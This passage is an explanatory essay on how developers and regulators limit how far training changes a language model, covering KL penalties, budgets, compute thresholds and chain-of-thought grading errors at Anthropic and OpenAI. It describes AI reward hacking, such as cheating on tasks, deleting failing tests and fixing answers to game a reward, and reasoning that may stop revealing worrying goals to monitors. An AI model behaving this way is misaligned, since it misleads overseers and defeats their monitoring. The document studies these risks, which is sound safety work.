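A penalty that counts every token can also lead a model to change its answer rather than its reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty applies to each token and the reward comes at the end. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. The reward depends only on the few tokens of the answer, and changing those adds far less to the penalty than changing the reasoning. The model can therefore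 score well with the least penalty by leaving its reasoning alone and always giving the same answer. The measured distance stays small, even though the answer no longer depends on the reasoning.

When a model is trained as an agent, much of the text in an episode comes from tools such as search engines or a command line. A tool responds to a given command in the same way whichever model issued it, so its output cancels from the log-ratio. The measurement should therefore include only the tokens the model wrote, each scored in the context of everything before it. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents to work in a terminal, excludes environment tokens from its divergence calculation for this reason. The result still doesn't measure the consequences of a command, since one that deletes a directory may differ by a single token from one that lists it.

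### Fixed penalties

With the usual KL penalty, the reward that training maximizes is

$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The weight β sets the penalty per nat of divergence but doesn't fix how far the model moves from the reference. If the proxy reward is normally distributed over the reference model's outputs with standard deviation σ, the best policy under this penalty lies σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference. For σ = 1 and β = 0.25, that is 8 nats. Doubling σ at the same β raises it to 32 nats. Ziegler and colleagues also found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

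The way a developer programs the penalty also affects how strongly it restrains the model. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good estimator of KL divergence can make a poor penalty. The pull back toward the reference should equal the log-ratio, which is 4.6 for an output that training has made 100 times as likely. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, minimizes k₃ directly, which gives that output a pull of only 0.99. Because this pull can never exceed 1, it falls further short as training makes an output more likely. For an output that has become 100 times less likely, the pull is 99 instead of 4.6. Minimizing k₁ directly is worse still, because the reference model drops out of the calculation and leaves only noise. Two laboratories that report the same β may therefore be restraining their models very differently.

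### Controllers that hold a target

To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary during some of them. They chose a target divergence D* and compared each new measurement D with it. The relative error e, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2, then changed β:

$$e=\frac{D-D^{*}}{D^{*}},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

With a target of 8 nats and a measurement of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps this at 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, and the model can keep drifting in the meantime.

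This is the closest thing in ordinary training to a divergence budget, but it treats 8 nats as a target rather than a limit. When the divergence is below 8 nats, the controller lowers β, which encourages more divergence. A safety budget would need a controller that can raise β but never lower it.

Controllers have failed in other ways. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to drop partway through a run with an adaptive controller because the model had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Maity describes a controller that treated negative estimates as safe and loosened the penalty. In the example, which is one run in a single-author preprint, the estimate rose from −0.09 to 2.89 within 150 steps while the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. Maity adds that keeping the estimate positive would not have been enough, because a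 penalty based only on the current value does not account for a divergence that is speeding up.

A cruder rule, closer to a cap, is to discard any run whose final divergence is too high. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller but also discarded every run that ended above 20, because it found that larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

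### Clipping limits each step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which GRPO builds, limits how far each update moves the model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) have the current model generate a batch of outputs and then update it several times on that batch. For each token, they divide its probability under the updated model by its probability when the model generated the batch. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the objective no longer rewards pushing it further out. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove that this clipping has exactly the same effect on each update as a KL penalty whose weight varies by sample.

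That penalty applies to the distance from the previous policy, which changes with every batch, so clipping doesn't limit the total distance. A token whose probability grew by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 batches would stay within the range every time, yet end up about 80 million times as likely, going from one in a billion to 8 percent.

Qi and colleagues criticize clipping for a different reason. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO blocks further movement, although only 1 percent of the total probability has moved. PPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is 0.81, although 19 percent has moved. Their replacement, DPPO, limits the amount of probability that moves, and it trained faster and more stably than clipping in their experiments. The change is a disadvantage for safety, however, because a cap on the worst-case ratio has to restrain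 rare tokens that become much more likely, and DPPO allows those increases.

### A budget as the input

With a Lagrange multiplier, a developer can state the limit and let the weight adjust itself. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, did this with limits on harm instead of distance. The model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answers questions about images. Han allowed it to help with at most 10 percent of harmful requests and to refuse at most 10 percent of harmless ones, and a separate scoring model estimated both rates. After every training step, each multiplier changed by

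$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+0.5\,(\text{estimated rate}-\text{budget})$$

within limits of 0 and 10. If the estimated harm rate is 23 percent, λ rises by 0.065, and harmful answers cost more reward at the next step. When the rate falls below the budget, λ shrinks again.

Without a budget, the trained model gave harmful answers to 12.2 percent of new adversarial prompts. Budgets of 20, 10 and 5 percent lowered this to 12.0, 7.6 and 6.5 percent. After 80 steps, the run with the 5 percent budget had still not met it, and its multiplier, λ, was still rising. A fixed λ could work about as well as a budget, but only if the right value was chosen. Fixing it at 2, its peak in the run with the 10 percent budget, gave 8.1 percent, while fixing it at 1.42, where it settled in that run, gave 12.0 percent. In one of three repeated runs, the budget lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 10.0 to 9.8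 percent.

The method requires a scorer that is accurate on average. If the scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier settles where the true rate equals the budget minus b. A freely available scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so a 10 percent budget required a true refusal rate of −6 percent, which is impossible. The multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, although it refused only 2 percent of harmless requests. Across three runs, harm averaged 7.6 percent, not much below the 8.9 percent of standard GRPO. After Han corrected the scorer with a few hundred labelled answers, harm fell to 4.8 percent. When Han deliberately made a scorer understate harm, the constraint became inactive.

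A divergence budget could use the same rule with measured nats in place of the harm rate, and it would be just as sensitive to errors. An estimator that reads half a nat too low would turn a budget of 8 nats into one of 8.5. A temperature mismatch that adds 6 nats would make a budget of 5 impossible to meet. A multiplier also corrects the run only gradually, so the run can exceed its budget for many steps. A hard cap needs a separate rule that stops the run or returns it to an earlier checkpoint.

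Budgeting harm directly seems better than budgeting distance when a scorer can detect the harm and it is common enough to count. Han's model with 4.8 percent harm had moved about twice as far from the reference as another version with 6.1 percent, so a cap on distance might have ruled out the safer model. Budgeting harm directly does not help with a one-in-a-million disaster, because the scorer would almost never encounter one.

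### What developers do now

According to Lambert's textbook, most human-feedback training in 2026 still penalized KL divergence from a reference model, usually with a small fixed weight. The training library open-instruct sets the weight to 0.05, and the TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller. But many reasoning models trained with automatic checkers have had no penalty.

Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives several reasons for dropping the penalty. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. The penalty also slows learning, and GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert and co-workers tested the penalty for *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training terminal agents that brought a 9-billion-parameter model to 33 percent on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. A small penalty made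 collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. The argument about checkers holds only when the checker is accurate, and the flawed one in Moya and colleagues' experiment was easy to exploit.

A training run can still measure divergence from the reference without penalizing it. Lambert shows the public logs of a run in which OLMo-2-7B, an open model, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy curve and treats a very large divergence as a likely sign of a bug. The run shows that divergence doesn't always grow out of control without a penalty, at least with this kind of reward, but it didn't test safety.

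| Training run or recipe | Weight on divergence from the reference | Other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Adjusted to hold a target in some runs | PPO clipping |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, 2024 | Adjusted, starting between 0.2 and 0.4 | Discarding runs above 20 |
| Han, 2026 | 0.02 | Budgets for harm and refusals |
| *Terminal-RSI*, 2026 | 0 | PPO clipping |
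| *Tmax*, 2026 | 0 | Small adjustments for stability |
| GLM-5, 2026 | None | Ignoring tokens that drift from the sampling distribution |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference model | Ignoring tokens outside a range of log-ratios |

Restraint has returned in the last two rows. Agents take 20 or more turns per episode, and developers often update the model while older episodes are still running. The model trained on an episode may then differ noticeably from the one that produced it, and the mismatch between the two programs widens the gap. In the *Tmax* runs, training was stable below 5 turns and became increasingly unstable past 10. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) also identifies this mismatch as a cause of instability.

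Qi and colleagues tested the remedy on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time. Without a limit on drift, the mismatch grew until performance collapsed. A limit measured from the training program's own probabilities also failed, but one measured from the probabilities of the program that had written the answers kept training stable. At most 0.5 percent of updates caused most of the damage, typically by sharply lowering the probability of a token that had been likely.

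These limits reset with every batch, as PPO's clipping does. They keep training stable, but a model can still move arbitrarily far from its starting point in small steps, so a divergence budget would need its own fixed reference model.

Whether dropping the penalty has made models less safe depends on what it was doing. One view is that it mostly acted sentence by sentence, keeping the text natural without changing the model's plans. Ziegler and colleagues used it partly to keep continuations coherent and on topic. The arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the reference model would decide to cheat on a task once in a thousand attempts and would then carry out the plan in ordinary language. A trained model that always cheated this way would be about 6.9 nats from the reference. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty would be 0.35 points of reward, much less than the gain if passing the task earns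 a full point. Gibberish that added 5 nats per token would incur a penalty of 125 points over 500 tokens.

In fine-tuning experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented most emergent misalignment, so the penalty can do more than keep text readable. But the misalignment was a side effect that the training data did not reward, so nothing offset the penalty for it. A KL penalty is probably better at suppressing changes that don't increase the reward than at preventing cheating that does.

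## Legal and company tests of how much a model has changed

Governments and AI companies already have rules for deciding when a new or modified model needs extra scrutiny. Most rely on training compute, and none of the main ones uses KL divergence. A divergence budget would have to supplement or replace them.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops a broadly capable model and puts it on the market. Providers generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps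 of arithmetic.

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks providers to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins and to keep tracking it afterwards, because companies allocate computers well before a large training run. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. Crossing the threshold does not limit how much compute the company may use, so a divergence budget that stopped training would be a much stricter rule.

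Estimating compute takes little more than multiplication. For many language models, it is roughly

$$C\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{training tokens}$$

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. A company can instead estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent.

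The compute total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges several models, it must include the compute used to train each one. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training reward models or the teacher models used in distillation.

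The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

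California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. This leaves the definition of a substantial change largely to the developer, who could already define it partly in nats.

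New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A divergence budget would also need outside auditors, and they would need much deeper access to models than checking compute requires.

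### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties usually cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the full duties for such models.

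The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications currently reach a third.

Harmful modifications can be far smaller. Kaczér and colleagues made a Qwen2.5 model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on only 5,400 subtly harmful answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long, that is 2.7 million tokens. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and a third of that is 6 trillion, so the fine-tuning used less than a millionth of the compute needed to trigger the rule.

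A relative limit also gives more freedom to companies that modify the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could spend 9 × 10²⁵ on modifying it and stay under the limit, although that is nine times the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. If four companies modified a model in turn, each could use 30 percent of the original compute and stay under the one-third limit, although together they would use 120 percent. The rule is only indicative, and the Commission can still judge such cases individually.

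The guidelines, however, treat everything the original provider does after the start of the large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. No amount of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by that provider counts as producing a new model. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

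According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the April 2025 draft would have counted the original provider's changes to its own model as a new model if they used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a third of the draft's threshold for a general-purpose model. The final version dropped this test, and the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule now applies only to downstream companies.

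This loophole is limited because the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life and its later compute still counts toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But no fixed amount of change obliges the provider to treat its own model as new. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that it is still unclear how much change creates a new general-purpose model under the Act.

### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference

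The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to a divergence budget. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this part of the code. Each comparison covers one systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, so a model can qualify for some risks but not others.

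A safe reference model has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment, which found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
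3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A second model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets these:

1. After looking for risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, all its scores are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
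3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company also has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and explain in its report to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. In return, it can skip the independent evaluation for that risk, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to test the model for it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updated report it would otherwise have to file every six months for its most capable models. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of a qualifying model's report. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find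 another or do the work it skipped.

The test can miss a change in behaviour that nobody has looked for, because it relies on benchmark scores and known differences. The models in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment might have scored no higher than the original on capability tests while becoming much more willing to give harmful answers. The third condition covers propensities, but it would catch this change only if the company knew about it. Measuring KL divergence on safety prompts could reveal a change and give the company a reason to investigate, although the change might be only in wording.

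The conditions also allow something like a reference reset, because a model that qualified as similarly safe could become the safe reference for the next one once the company had completed the assessment and sent in the report. If each of ten releases scored one point higher on a benchmark than the model before it, and one point was small enough to disregard, the last would score ten points above the first reference. A company can avoid this drift by comparing every release with the first reference as well as the latest.

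### Proposals to measure behaviour directly

In a study for the Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of behavioural change that regulators might use to decide when a modified model is new. They left it to policymakers to set the thresholds.

The first measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and modified models' capability levels in four cognitive domains. If the levels go from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 4, 4, 3 and 5, the distance is 2. This distance is much easier to track across several modifications than KL divergence. The sum over successive modifications is never less than the distance from the first model to the last, and the two are equal if no capability goes up in one modification and down in another. However, the measure covers only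 capabilities, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that propensities, and so the risk, could change while capabilities stay the same.

The second measure compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

Here c is the chance, averaged over the questions, that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. c₀ is the value of c expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. A score of 1 means both models are always certain of the same answer.

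However, an unchanged model can score zero on this measure. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every four-option question and splits the other 0.2 equally. If it is compared with an exact copy of itself, c is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)², or 0.653, and c₀ is the same. A regulator would therefore have to compare the modified model's score with the score the original gets against itself, which isn't necessary with KL divergence because it is always zero between identical models.

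Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to measure change in general-purpose models by capability levels, because agreement on individual questions depends heavily on which benchmarks the tester picks. They knew of no way to predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. If they are right, a developer can't set a reliable divergence budget just by limiting training time or data, and has to measure the model during training. Best-of-n sampling is an exception, because the choice of n limits the worst-case ratio in advance.

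### What makes a company test again

AI companies have also used compute to schedule their own safety tests. They usually measured "effective compute", which rises with better training methods as well as with more operations. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, each of its operations counts as two.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under these multiples, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at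 Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rule to require a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable", which could mean a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic said it used calendar time for the second trigger because it couldn't measure the effect of such improvements more precisely. Six months is a crude substitute, since a model could change a great deal in a week or hardly at all in half a year. KL divergence would at least measure the change in the model itself, though it wouldn't show whether the model had become more capable or whether its users had better tools.

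The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 version covers new frontier models, significant changes in how it deploys a model, and updated or distilled models that are unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions call for regular testing, with alert levels set low enough to leave a margin before the next test. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months. Using judgement lets companies account for changes that a compute count would miss, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a test is overdue. A threshold in nats would again give outsiders a number to check, but they would need access to the models.

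The EU code, which all three companies have signed, still requires trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. It suggests basing them on time, training compute, stages of development or inference compute, for example. A company can choose something else if it explains and justifies the choice, so it could use divergence without changing the code. Signatories must also update their report to the AI Office if further training materially changes a model's capabilities or propensities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The code doesn't give a number for "materially", and measured divergence could help a company decide when to look more closely.

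### Why regulators chose compute

Compute has practical advantages that are hard to match. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Commission's research centre, that a company can estimate compute before training and that compute has historically tracked capability. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model, for example by asking the company that rented out the chips. A very large run needs a large cluster, which is hard to hide, although Erben and colleagues treat detecting undeclared runs as a separate problem.

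They recommend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even for this purpose, the threshold needs regular updating. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures other than compute.

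The link between compute and capability has also weakened. The research group Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since produced large gains with much less compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes is the model o1 was built on. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

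DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved its score on a mathematics competition from about 10 percent to 71 percent after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. A company that did the same to another company's model would stay under the one-third rule. The thresholds are supposed to track capability gains like this one. Compute is an even worse guide to changes in propensities, as the fine-tuning on 5,400 answers showed.

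When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, much of the relevant compute was used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Under the EU guidelines, the teacher's own training doesn't count toward the student's total. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Measuring a student's divergence from its teacher also leaves out the teacher's own training.

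Training compute also leaves out changes made after training. Tools such as web search can make a model much more capable without further training. Best-of-n sampling uses no training compute either, but an auditor who measured divergence on the final outputs would count it. Adding a web browser could change what the system does in the world without much change in the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

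Compute is therefore better for choosing which companies and models to examine, while divergence is better for tracking how much a model has changed since its last examination. If regulators replaced compute thresholds with divergence, they would have no way to pick out a powerful new model that has no trusted predecessor.

| Property | Training compute | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer know it in advance? | Yes, approximately | Usually not, though best-of-n sampling has a known limit |
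| What does an outsider need to check it? | Records of chips and running time | Both models, a set of prompts and the sampling settings |
| Is it hard to hide? | Yes, for very large runs | No, if the developer chooses the prompts or the reference model |
| Does it add up across training runs? | Yes | Not in general |
| Can regulators compare companies by it? | Roughly | Only with matching methods and comparable reference models |
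| Does it cover a new pretraining run? | Yes | Only if a suitable reference model exists |
| Does it register a small but harmful fine-tuning run? | Barely | Often, if the prompts bring out the changed behaviour |
| Does it count selection among outputs? | Only for outputs used in training | Yes, if measured on the final outputs |
| Does it show how much a teacher was optimized? | No | No |

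## A limit already in use: not grading a model's reasoning

Laws and company policies are mostly based on compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have a rule that limits optimization pressure directly. Both try not to reward or penalize a model for what it writes in its private reasoning, so the intended pressure on that reasoning is zero. In 2026 both disclosed that they had exceeded this limit, in Anthropic's case repeatedly. The rule covers only one part of a model's output and doesn't involve KL divergence, but the breaches are good evidence of how such a limit works in practice.

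### What the rule forbids

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to try different strategies in this text and recognize their mistakes. Developers want to read it because it can show why a model did something. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test from a program, the finished code may look fine, but the reasoning may show that the agent deleted the test because it was in the way. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI uses this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural tests.

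If a grader scores the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing.

Korbak and Carroll, two researchers at OpenAI, describe the company's rule as a commitment not to apply optimization pressure "directly" to the reasoning of frontier models. The reward may depend on a model's answer and any actions, but not on the content of its reasoning. Training still changes the reasoning indirectly, because reasoning that leads to rewarded answers or actions becomes more likely.

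Anthropic had a similar practice. In December 2025, it updated its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Its April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, extended the principle to monitors that read a network's internal activations and listed two exceptions.

There were two exceptions, one of which was a mistake. The other was in supervised fine-tuning. Some of the training data came from transcripts of earlier models, and Anthropic had filtered these transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. Filtering is a form of selection, and a filter that kept half the transcripts would move the training data 0.69 nats from the unfiltered set.

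### Anthropic's repeated errors

A technical error let the code that calculates rewards read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

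A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported accidental exposure in "a small fraction of episodes". Anthropic gave numbers in August, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, stressing that they are lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

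Outside critics argued that Anthropic could have caught the error in Mythos Preview cheaply. Someone who knew what to look for could have taken 100 random episodes and read exactly what the reward code received. The critics guessed that noticing the problem in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. The arithmetic supports them for the larger exposures but not for the smaller ones:

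| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning, August estimate | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

Mythos Preview's reported share fell from about 8 percent in April to 5.1 percent in August. The August figures count only exposed episodes that Anthropic then trained on, which may explain the drop. A budget would have to specify whether it limits all exposed episodes or only those used in training, since a developer could otherwise report whichever share is lower.

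### OpenAI's scan of past training

OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in May 2026. During part of the reinforcement learning for some of its released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that graded transcripts could read the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this after it built an automated system to detect such grading and ran it on records of past training.

The company then investigated whether the grading had made the models' reasoning less useful to a monitor, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions. It also tested how well a monitor could read the affected models, and ran experiments that trained models with graded reasoning. All but one of these experiments had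 more affected samples than any released model.

OpenAI had shown a draft to outside researchers, who published a review. They largely agreed with the conclusion, and their lead reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the grading had raised. The draft had left out facts the reviewer needed to judge some of its main claims, and OpenAI added most of those facts before publishing. The reviewer still thought the evidence would not convince someone who assumed the worst about anything OpenAI had left unsaid.

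Two doubts remained. One was that the comparison between graders might miss small effects. If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3 percent of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1 percent of scores. The other was that OpenAI's experiments covered only certain properties of the reasoning. Training may change some properties much faster than others, and a rare but important one could change without affecting the average. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the grading had made the models less likely to mention goals or other things that would worry their developers.

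### How much pressure an exposed episode applies

The number of exposed episodes measures how often a grader could have responded to the reasoning, not how often it did. One commenter on Anthropic's error argued that it was probably harmless, because the reward in tasks such as office work should depend only on whether the model finished the job. This is a good argument when the grader is a simple program that checks a file. But Anthropic reported that the reasoning had also reached learned reward models in some cases, and these can respond to anything in the text they receive.

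A developer can test this directly by changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and scoring the episode again. If the score never changes by more than its usual random variation, the exposure applied little or no pressure.

The OpenAI reviewer combined exposure and influence in a rough calculation. Let N be the total amount of reinforcement learning, f the share with exposed reasoning, and s the strength of the reasoning's effect on the score, from 0 for no effect to 1 if the score depends on nothing else. Then

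$$\text{equivalent training on the reasoning alone}\approx N\times f\times s$$

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reviewer guessed that N might be ten trillion tokens, and took f as 1.5 percent and s as at most 1 percent. The result is 1.5 billion tokens, which is equivalent to grading only the reasoning over that much text. That could be more training than was used in almost all published research on how quickly grading damages the reasoning. A large enough training run can therefore make even a 1.5 percent exposure with a slight effect on scores matter.

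The formula assumes that a weak influence on many episodes has the same effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. Theory predicts this for very small training steps. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it, but thought the companies' training teams probably knew much more. Outsiders also don't have access to N, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. An auditor who received only the percentage could not tell whether it represented a million tokens or a billion.

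One large advantage of counting exposure over measuring KL divergence is that the counts add up. If one training run has 20,000 exposed episodes and the next has 30,000, the total is 50,000, whatever direction each run moved the model. Counting also requires no reference model or set of prompts, only a record of what each grader received.

### Whether the exposure did harm

In April, Anthropic didn't know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In one reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, so the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Anthropic also warned that monitoring a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect whether the model is trying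 to do harm. Its critics acknowledged that the company's safety case relied little on readable reasoning, and that these mistakes might not be typical of its work on safeguards it considered more important.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran several tests, including some that OpenAI had made public so that other developers could report comparable results. Mythos 5 did about as well as other Claude models on the public tests, which check whether the reasoning shows the steps needed for a correct answer. From all its tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, and about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model before release, expected it to be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models, but had substantial caveats about its methods.

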